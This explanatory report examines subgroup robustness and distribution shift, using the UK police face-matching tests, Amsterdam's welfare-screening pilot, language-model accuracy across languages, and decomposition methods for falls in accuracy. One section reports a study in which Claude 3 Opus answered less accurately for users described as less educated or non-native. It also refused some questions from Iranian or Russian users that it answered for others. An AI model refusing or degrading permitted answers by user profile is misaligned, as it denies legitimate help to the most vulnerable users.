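This may partly explain why robust training helps less with data in tables. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model, in more than 340,000 configurations, on eight data sets covering subjects such as income, diabetes and reoffending. The groups were mostly defined by race and sex. Ensembles of decision trees, trained only for average performance, matched or beat group DRO and the fairness methods on worst-group accuracy. Another method scored higher on two data sets, but the differences weren't statistically significant. So training for average loss doesn't always leave a large gap that a better objective could close. The worst failures come from data sets like Waterbirds, where a strong shortcut gives the wrong answer for a small group.

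### Do larger pretrained models narrow the gap?

Pretraining alone does not fix the problem, since the networks that scored 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% on their worst groups were all pretrained. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. Larger models had worst-group accuracy up to 40 points higher, but only when the classes in the training data were suitably balanced (with as many blond as non-blond people, for example). Without that balance, or with the wrong balancing method, extra size made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it. This fits the memorisation account fairly well, because balancing the classes changes how much of the data the shortcut explains.

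Newer pretraining can help. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), DeBERTa-v3, a later language model, had much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than BERT. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

The broadest recent evidence is about models that match images with text. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of them, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Without further training, each model picked which of several descriptions best fitted a picture. The paper measured average accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object,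 such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead it.

The table gives the rank correlation between each model property and the models' results. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

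Larger models are often trained on more or better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. Increasing the size raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars average is weak evidence that size does harm, because worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, sometimes by more than 40 points. But these results do show that developers can't count on a larger network to help the worst group. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars group.

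Sarridis and colleagues give more weight to the quality of the training data. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on their worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the 25-point gap to filtering alone, which seems too strong because the two averages come from different kinds of model. They also report results for a filtered and an unfiltered collection of about a billion examples each, drawn from the same source. Models trained on these two collections both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on the filtered one did far better, at 81.1% against 52.7%.

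Many of these models do well on CelebA. The SigLIP family averaged 87.0% accuracy on the worst group, close to what group DRO achieved with labels for every group. These models never trained on the CelebA task, so they could not learn its particular link between sex and hair colour, though they can pick up similar links from the web. Sarridis and colleagues tested no proprietary models and nothing above 3.6 billion parameters, so their results do not show how the leading models of 2026 would do on UrbanCars.

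## What have deployed systems shown?

The makers of Waterbirds knew the share of every group and could set it. People who run a real system usually know less about the shares of its groups and have less control over them. If the system seems to be doing worse, the mix of its users may have changed, or the cases within some group may have. It's also possible that nothing has changed and someone has only now measured a gap that was there from the start.

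Most of the known gaps in UK police face matching and in language models seem to be old ones that testers uncovered. By contrast, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally in testing but not in live use. A change in the proportions of the two groups can't explain the difference.

### Face matching on the UK Police National Database

UK police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, can search it against these photographs. The software gives each one a similarity score and returns the closest as candidates, and it can leave out any that score below a chosen threshold. A trained operator and an investigating officer must then compare the faces themselves and look for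 other evidence. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory ran an independent test of the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, for the Home office, the UK's interior ministry. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

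In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a custody-style photograph of the volunteer. The true positive rate is the share of these that returned the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer wasn't in the database, so any candidate was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database. A higher threshold removes more of these false candidates but loses some true ones.

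| Threshold | True positives, all (%) | False positives, all (%) | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The 5.5% figure combines a rate of 9.9% for Black women with a rate of 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

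The differences between white volunteers and the other two ethnic groups are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. Each volunteer supplied about ten searches, so one person whose face is often falsely matched could affect a group's rate. The 0.04% rate for white volunteers has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as it would if a single volunteer accounted for all of that group's false matches. A claim that the rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women (9.9% against 0.1%) therefore depends on very few false matches among white women.

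The rates are for the demographic group of the person in the search picture. The people at risk are those in the database, who may become suspects because they look like someone else, but most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture.

### What the overall rate hides

The overall false positive rate depends heavily on whose faces the police search for. Suppose that, among searches for people who aren't in the database, 90% are for white people, 5% for Asian people and 5% for Black people. At a threshold of 0.8, the weighted sum gives

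0.90 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 4.0 + 0.05 × 5.5 ≈ 0.51%.

With the same software and threshold, the rate for a mix of 50% white, 25% Asian and 25% Black people is 2.4%, nearly five times as high. These mixes are illustrative and don't estimate the mix of people the police search for.

The laboratory did a similar calculation with official population figures, at a threshold of 0.7. About 34% of searches for an absent person would return a false candidate if searches were spread evenly over the six combinations of ethnicity and sex. The figure would be 15% if searches followed the 2021 census for England and Wales, and 13% if they followed arrest numbers.

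A force that saw only the 13% figure would not know how unevenly the false matches were spread across groups. Black women were about 1% of the people arrested in those six groups but 9% of the false top candidates. White men were 69% of those arrested and 29% of the false top candidates. They were still the largest group among the false candidates because they made up so many of the arrests. The laboratory concluded that the mix of search pictures can affect who appears on the lists more than the software's bias does.

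These figures come from a test and are not error rates in actual police use. The test photographs were mostly clear, while many police pictures come from phones or security cameras. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. Black women probably make up a much smaller share of the real database than of the test one, which would reduce their false matches, but the real database could still contain more of them. At 1% of its 19 million photographs, there would be 190,000, compared with about 30,000 in the test.

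The laboratory measured a hidden gap, but its results don't show that the mix of faces searched had changed. Police had used the updated software since 2021, and Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. The number of searches has grown. Police ran more than half a million in total between 2018 and 2024, then 291,341 in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of an official inspection. The mix of faces may have changed as use expanded, but these counts don't measure it.

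### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the laboratory's report came out. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) uses documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to show that the council then ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. A month later the council reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

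That fall doesn't show how many correct leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removed all the false matches and lowered the share of true matches found by only about eight percentage points. If police pictures were as clear as the test photographs, nearly all the searches that stopped returning a match would have been returning only the wrong people. But a blurred picture can also lower the score of a true match, so the police could have lost many correct leads. To find out, they would need to know which potential matches at the lower threshold were correct.

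Results also differ between groups at a high threshold. At 0.9, the software made no false matches in the test, but it found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. Black men had one of the lowest false positive rates at 0.8 but the lowest true positive rate at 0.9 (83.0%). Raising the threshold therefore replaces the gap in false matches with a smaller gap in missed matches. The smaller gap is easier to defend if a missed match does less harm than a wrongful investigation, though victims of crime might weigh those harms differently.

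The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It added that trained officers review every result. In its published summary, it said the bias arose in a limited set of circumstances and reported a true positive rate of over 99% at the setting police use.

Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. In the laboratory's test, the true positive rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or lower. If the Home Office's figure comes from that test, the police's threshold was in the range where the gap in false positives is large.

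Several public bodies were slow to learn of the problem or to disclose it. Ministers first learned of it in October 2024, according to a government answer collected in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

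As of November 2025, police forces hadn't reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. That is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because forces might not have recognised or recorded such cases, and an innocent person can be questioned without being arrested. DIGIT quoted the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners as saying that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

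### The 2026 inspection and the replacement software

The government asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, lists several failures in the human checks. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

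The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This weakens the Home Office's argument that human review protects the public from the bias. Review can catch false matches, but only if the reviewers understand the software's results. Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, so the laboratory's results are a poor guide to accuracy in those searches.

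CaraComp reports that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold briefly went up. The difference could come from a lower threshold, a larger database or different pictures, so by itself it isn't evidence of more errors.

Idemia makes the replacement software. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) states that this software can achieve high search accuracy at settings where the laboratory found no significant demographic variation. The old software also had no significant gap in false positives at settings of 0.85 and above, but it found fewer of the right people at those settings. If the new software's advantage holds up in use, police won't have to give up as many true matches to remove the gap.

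The Home Office had expected to bring the replacement into operation in 2026, but it said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, that forces could start adopting it from 2027. It also announced plans for a watchdog with enforcement powers and for rigorous, independent bias tests of any facial recognition technology that police use. Separately, Local Government Lawyer reported that the data protection regulator had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. Its advice included checking that facial recognition systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias.

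### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model, called Smart Check, to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigations can delay payments, and by the city's figures more than half of them found no wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. Their joint account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

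The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to predict whether an application needed investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They judged fairness by whether different groups were equally likely to be wrongly investigated, which is one of several possible criteria.

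Leaving out the sensitive characteristics didn't make the model treat the groups equally. In the city's first test, in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men at a 14% higher rate than women. The city hadn't yet put the model into use, so the mix of people hadn't changed. The model had picked up these gaps in training, presumably through features that differ between the groups.

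The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they adopt a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had contained meaningful errors, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more weight to those with a Western nationality. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the training data contain 100 investigations in each group, and that 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones involved errors.

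- Each non-Western case with an error counts as two thirds of a case, so the 60 count as 40. The 40 cases without errors count in full, which makes errors half of the weighted total.
- Each Western case with an error counts as one and a half cases, so the 40 count as 60. The other 60 count in full, and errors are again half of the total.

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict an error, so the model is less likely to rely on a feature just because it is more common in one group. After the actual reweighting, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in testing. It also seemed better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, with a 20% improvement in accuracy in internal tests.

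The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry by the Municipality of Amsterdam in the Dutch register of government algorithms. Human staff reviewed the same applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the old process, though the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the reverse of its original bias. The journalists also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city hadn't looked for.

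A change in the shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants can't have caused this reversal. If both groups have the same rate of wrongful flags, their rates stay equal when one group grows. At least one group's rate must have changed in the pilot, which could have happened for several reasons.

The pilot cases may have differed from the training cases. The model was trained on people the city had chosen to investigate, but in the pilot it scored new applications, many of which no caseworker would have picked out. The Dutch applicants in the training data were therefore not typical of Dutch applicants in general, especially if caseworkers had been too ready to suspect Dutch nationals. Reweighting the training data can balance two groups within it, but can't add examples of the kinds of people the city didn't investigate.

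The mix within the Dutch group may also have changed. If the group included more parents than before, for example, and the model tended to flag parents wrongly, the rate for Dutch applicants as a whole would rise. Someone who defined the groups by both nationality and parenthood might then call this a subpopulation shift. The journalists' finding about parents makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that the share of parents changed.

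Some of the reversal could be chance, because the comparison uses only wrongful flags, and 1,600 applications would produce far fewer than 1,600 of them. Paul de Koning, the city official in charge of the project, wanted about another year of testing. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, had to defend the model to the public, and he stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for an outside consultancy.

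Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women, or those in certain districts, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect. The pilot supports his broader point that balancing the listed groups in the old data doesn't guarantee balance elsewhere, though it doesn't confirm his prediction about migrant women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that stopping it wasn't a neutral choice. The city went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

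The register entry still describes the model as fairer across groups than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. Those statements fit the tests before the pilot, but a reader who relied on them alone would get the wrong impression of how the model performed in live use. The entry does list the model as out of use.

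### Language models as their users spread

When people in new countries start using a language model, the share of conversations in each language can change, which can change the model's average accuracy for its users. To measure this effect, a developer would need the model's accuracy in each language and counts of conversations by language at two dates. Public tests provide only the accuracy figures. The gaps between languages in those figures show how much a change in the mix of languages could matter.

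In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested language models on grammar in 101 languages. Their benchmark has 121,305 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and the other with a single wrong word form. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. They divided the languages into tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

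The table gives the average for the largest tested model in each of six families, with every language in a tier counted equally. A base model is trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences, and is closer to what people use in a chatbot.

| Amount of web text | Languages | Base models (%) | Post-trained models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
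| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.85 | 94.51 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.86 | 89.94 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.21 | 79.00 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.31 | 62.53 |

Base models are 32.5 points more accurate in the top tier than in the lowest, where they score only 15 points above chance. Post-training lowers accuracy by the fewest points in the lowest tier, but that tier loses 18% of its advantage over chance, compared with 7% for the top tier.

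Base models average 81.85% across all 101 languages. Languages in the lowest tier carry 36% of the weight in that average, and the seven best-resourced languages carry only 7%. This weighting suits a study of languages, but not a chatbot whose users mostly write in English, Russian or Spanish.

For such a chatbot, the average would react very weakly to new users in the lowest tier. Suppose 99% of its use is in top-tier languages and 1% in the lowest tier. If the lowest tier's share grows to 5%, average accuracy on this test falls from 97.5% to 96.2%. A fivefold increase in the worst-served users costs 1.3 points, which a developer could easily miss or put down to something else. (This mix is invented, and it leaves out the two middle tiers.)

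Developers also keep replacing their models, so the accuracy for each group changes along with the mix of languages. In the lowest tier, base model scores rose from 66.72% for Gemma 3 to 68.61% for Gemma 4, and from 63.26% for Qwen 3 to 66.25% for Qwen 3.5. Among the post-trained versions, Qwen improved by four points but Gemma got slightly worse. The average could therefore stay about the same because a better model offset a harder mix, or because an easier mix offset a worse model.

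The lowest tier is a poor stand-in for people who speak less common languages, because it includes Gothic, which has been extinct for centuries, and because accuracy varies a great deal among its languages. The result also depends on how the test presents the sentences. Chen and Jumelet got higher scores, especially in the languages with little text, when they put a short introduction in the same language before each sentence. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the simplest version of the test doesn't bring out everything a model knows.

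Grammar is also a narrow measure, but similar gaps appear in other tasks. *DEPART* combines 15 tests for seven open models. The gap in average score between the lowest and highest resource classes is wider for reasoning (0.382 to 0.714) than for understanding (0.432 to 0.680). Different tests cover different languages, which could distort these averages, but the pattern remains when scores are first standardised within each test.

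The models in *DEPART* score poorly on mostly the same languages, so switching to another model may not help speakers of those languages much. The best predictor of a language's score is how closely a model's internal representation of it resembles that of English. Each standard deviation of additional similarity is associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. An evaluator could use this similarity to guess which new users a model will serve badly before a test exists in their language. The relationship doesn't prove that increasing the similarity would raise accuracy.

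### English is not always the best language

The amount of text in a language doesn't fully determine how well a model handles that language. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models short scenarios in 12 languages and asked a question about each. For example, one scenario states who deceived whom, and the question is whether a particular person deceived another. They also asked native speakers the same questions.

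| Accuracy (%) | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English wasn't the top language for any of the models, ranking sixth of 12 for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, English was among the five best languages, and the differences among those five weren't statistically significant. GPT-4o did ten points better in Catalan than in English, although far less Catalan text exists. All three models did worst in Japanese, even though Japanese text is plentiful, and their accuracy was not far above chance for a yes-or-no question.

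If Spanish speakers replaced some of a model's English-speaking users, average accuracy on this test would rise for all three models, so a developer who expects more Spanish speakers can't assume that it will fall. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The results are still a reason for evaluators to measure accuracy in the languages they care about instead of ranking those languages by how much online text each has.

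### The same question from different users

Gaps can also arise between people who write in the same language. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a model's answer depends on who seems to be asking. They added a short invented biography of the user before each question from two existing tests, one on science and one on common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin.

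The questions stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the answers came from the biography. This makes the study better evidence of how the models treat different users than a comparison of real conversations, where users also ask different questions. Accuracy fell significantly when the user had less formal education or wasn't a native speaker of English, and it fell most when both were true. Claude 3 Opus was also less accurate on both tests with users from Iran than with equally educated users from the United States.

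Some of the loss came from refusals. MIT News' account of the research, *Study*, reports that Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused some questions from less educated Iranian or Russian users on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy, but answered the same questions correctly for other users. The model could evidently answer these questions, so more training data on those subjects wouldn't have closed this part of the gap.

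The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, which were all available by 2024, so its error rates may not apply to models in use in late 2026. Real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can gradually learn the same facts about them. A test that sends each question without any history would then miss the difference, even if it contained the right mix of questions.

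## When accuracy falls in use, is the group mix to blame?

An evaluator who knows each group's share and accuracy at two dates can calculate how much of a fall in overall accuracy came from a change in the group mix. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version that uses regression, and Oaxaca applied his to the pay gap between men and women. Economists now call the method the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

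### Splitting a fall in two

Take the earlier example of a model with 96% accuracy in a common group and 60% in a rare one. Suppose that after a year in use these figures are 94% and 55%, and that the rare group's share has grown from 5% to 30%. Average accuracy was 94.2% and is now

0.70 × 94 + 0.30 × 55 = 82.3.

We can split the fall of 11.9 points by changing the mix and the group accuracies one at a time. If the mix changes first, the average drops to 85.2, and the new accuracies then lower it to 82.3. If the accuracies change first, the average drops to 92.05, and the new mix then lowers it to 82.3.

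| Points lost | Due to the mix | Due to change within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Accuracies change first | 9.75 | 2.15 |
| Average of the two | 9.375 | 2.525 |

The order matters because the gap between the groups grew from 36 points to 39. Moving 25% of the cases to the rare group lowers average accuracy by 0.25 × 36 = 9.0 points with the old gap and 0.25 × 39 = 9.75 points with the new one. The 0.75-point difference comes from the two changes together. If both groups had lost the same amount of accuracy, the order would make no difference.

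Which order to use depends on the practical question. The average would have fallen by 9.0 points if only the users had changed, and it would rise by 9.75 points if the old mix of users returned now. Restoring the old group accuracies would gain only 2.15 points with the old users but 2.9 with the current ones, so 2.9 is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to repair the model.

Averaging the two orders divides the extra 0.75 points equally. This applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) note that there is generally no reason to prefer one order, so averaging is sensible when a report needs a single figure. But the developer can't use the averaged figure to work out what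 a repair would gain.

The full split needs correct answers and group membership from both periods. The first order needs only the old group accuracies, the new shares and the new overall accuracy. The evaluator calculates the 9.0 points and subtracts them from the total fall to get the 2.9. This helps when the recent sample has too few cases from the rare group to measure its accuracy reliably.

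Neither part shows that a better model could have prevented the fall. In a simulation, *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) found that even the best possible predictor's accuracy changed as the population changed, because some populations are harder to predict.

### The average can rise while every group gets worse

Suppose the group accuracies fall as before, from 96% to 94% and from 60% to 55%, but the rare group shrinks from 30% of cases to 5%. The average then rises from 85.2% to 92.05%. This is Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951. A trend that appears in every group can reverse in the combined data.

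The split shows that change within the groups lowers average accuracy by between 2.15 and 2.9 points, a problem hidden by the 9.0 to 9.75 points that the change in mix adds.

A reversal like this needs a large gap between groups. If the gap were only five points, moving 25% of the cases to the group with higher accuracy would raise the average by 1.25 points, too little to offset a two-point decline in both groups.

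### Groups that appear or disappear

A group that appears only in the recent data has no earlier accuracy to compare with, so the simple split can't show whether the model got worse for that group. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) addresses this problem in credit scoring. Lenders often judge a scoring model by its Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who repay and those who don't. A large fall in the statistic can trigger a formal review.

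Wang's procedure first resamples the data many times to check that the fall is larger than chance would explain and exceeds a limit set in advance. Next it separates out loan products that exist in only one of the periods, and reweights the old loans in the remaining products to match the current product mix. If the fall is still too large, the procedure reweights the old loans again to match the current borrowers' characteristics. It treats any remaining fall as possible deterioration of the model itself.

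The reweighting is necessary because this statistic, unlike accuracy, is not a weighted average of its values in each group. Wang always adjusts for the mix before other causes, which corresponds to the 9.0 points in the example, not the 9.75. The last step measures whatever change is left over, so it would also include the effects of changes in anything the lender didn't record. Wang tested the procedure only in simulations.

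### Splitting a fall without named groups

Evaluators often don't know which groups matter. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method that compares inputs rather than groups. It separates changes in how often each kind of input occurs from changes in the relation between inputs and right answers.

An evaluator can only compare the old and new relations for inputs that occur in both data sets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the old and new data, then

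s(x) is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Write P for the old distribution of inputs and Q for the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the old and new data. The increase in loss is the sum of three terms:

- **harder familiar inputs:** the mean of R_P over S, minus its mean over P
- **changed relation:** the mean of R_Q − R_P over S
- **unfamiliar inputs:** the mean of R_Q over Q, minus its mean over S.

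The method estimates these terms by training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. When there are equal numbers of old and new cases, each old case is weighted by its estimated probability of being new, and each new case by its estimated probability of being old. The method needs features and correct answers from both data sets, but no group labels.

The same method works if group membership is the only input. In the two-group example, the shared mix is about 90% common and 10% rare, and the three terms are 1.66, 2.29 and 7.95 points. The mix accounts for the first and third terms, which total 9.61 points. This total lies between the answers from the two orders.

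Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. A change in the relation between the inputs and employment accounted for 6.29 percentage points of the loss, a shift toward familiar but harder inputs for 0.78, and unfamiliar inputs for 1.35. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher on average in Maryland. When they added it and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

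The "changed relation" in this test therefore came from a difference in the mix of an attribute that the model's data didn't include. A large middle term means that the recorded features don't explain the fall, but a change in the shares of unrecorded groups might still explain it.

The method gave a different result when the cause was age. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under did much worse on the general population, and unfamiliar inputs accounted for 17.21 points of the loss. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, unfamiliar inputs accounted for 5.15 points and familiar but harder inputs for 2.03. Reweighting that second training set, without adding data, raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

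The split also depends on how the evaluator represents the inputs. Cai and colleagues applied it to the satellite images described earlier, using the features each network had learned. A network with standard training lost about 7.4 points on later images, almost all because the frequency of the features had changed. Training another network to make old and new images hard to tell apart mostly moved the loss from one term to another. That network still lost about 7.0 points, but 5.29 of them came from a changed relation between its features and the right answers.

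Other researchers have since used the split. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses it to test a pretrained model for tables, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses it to compare consumers simulated by language models with real ones. The split works only for measures that average a loss over cases, which excludes worst-group accuracy, and it fails if the old and new inputs don't overlap at all.

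*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual measure of change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is ill-defined when some inputs occur in only one population, and proposes a replacement. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the relation only on inputs that both populations share. They attribute any loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs to the change in inputs. This is a convention, because nobody knows what the old relation would have been for those inputs.

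Dividing a changed relation between inputs and outcome among individual features is even riskier. Quintero and colleagues show that two common machine-learning techniques for doing this can indicate a changed relation when only the inputs differ. In their simplest example, the outcome is the sum of two features in both populations, but one feature has a higher mean in the second. Functional ANOVA, one of the two techniques, centres each feature's effect on its own population's mean, so the effect appears to have changed. An opposite error in the constant term cancels this error, so the overall split between changed inputs and a changed relation stays correct even though the breakdown by feature is wrong.

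### How common is each kind of change?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, applied the method of Cai and colleagues to real data on income, house moves, health insurance, road accidents and taxi trips. The first version of their paper examines 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than eight points between the training population and the new one. In 87.2% of the pairs, a changed relation accounted for more than half of the fall, and in 70.2% it accounted for more than 60%. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80% for pairs where it was the main cause.)

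This is good evidence against assuming that a large fall comes from the recorded mix. It is weaker evidence about a model whose users change gradually, because most of the comparisons are between places, such as California and Puerto Rico, while a deployed model often stays in one place over time. Liu and colleagues describe six natural shifts in detail, and changed inputs mattered more in only one, a change over time in health insurance coverage in New York between 2010 and 2017. They also chose pairs with large falls in accuracy, which could leave out many mix changes that do moderate harm.

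Some of the changed relations again reflect missing features. When the income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, adding each person's command of English as a feature greatly reduced the loss from a changed relation. Adding this feature made no significant difference when the model moved to South Dakota.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) similarly concludes that changes in inputs or label frequencies alone can't explain the falls in performance. In its real-data tests, reweighting the training data to correct for these changes recovered at most 15% of the lost performance. But it also suggests that the samples were probably too small for reweighting to work well, which makes the small recovery weaker evidence about the cause.

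Evidence from outside machine learning points the other way. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 replications of social science experiments at 65 sites. On a standardised scale, the relation between participants' recorded characteristics and their outcomes often changed less than the characteristics themselves. The change in the relation was still too large to ignore, and adjusting for the characteristics didn't fully explain the differences between sites. The sites were trying to run the same experiments in the same way, so these results may understate how much relations change between a model's training data and its use.

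Splitting the average drop in accuracy into its causes can also hide which subgroups are most affected. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed tests that search for subgroups with large drops in accuracy and then for the features that explain them. A health insurance model trained in Nebraska lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana overall, and 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data.

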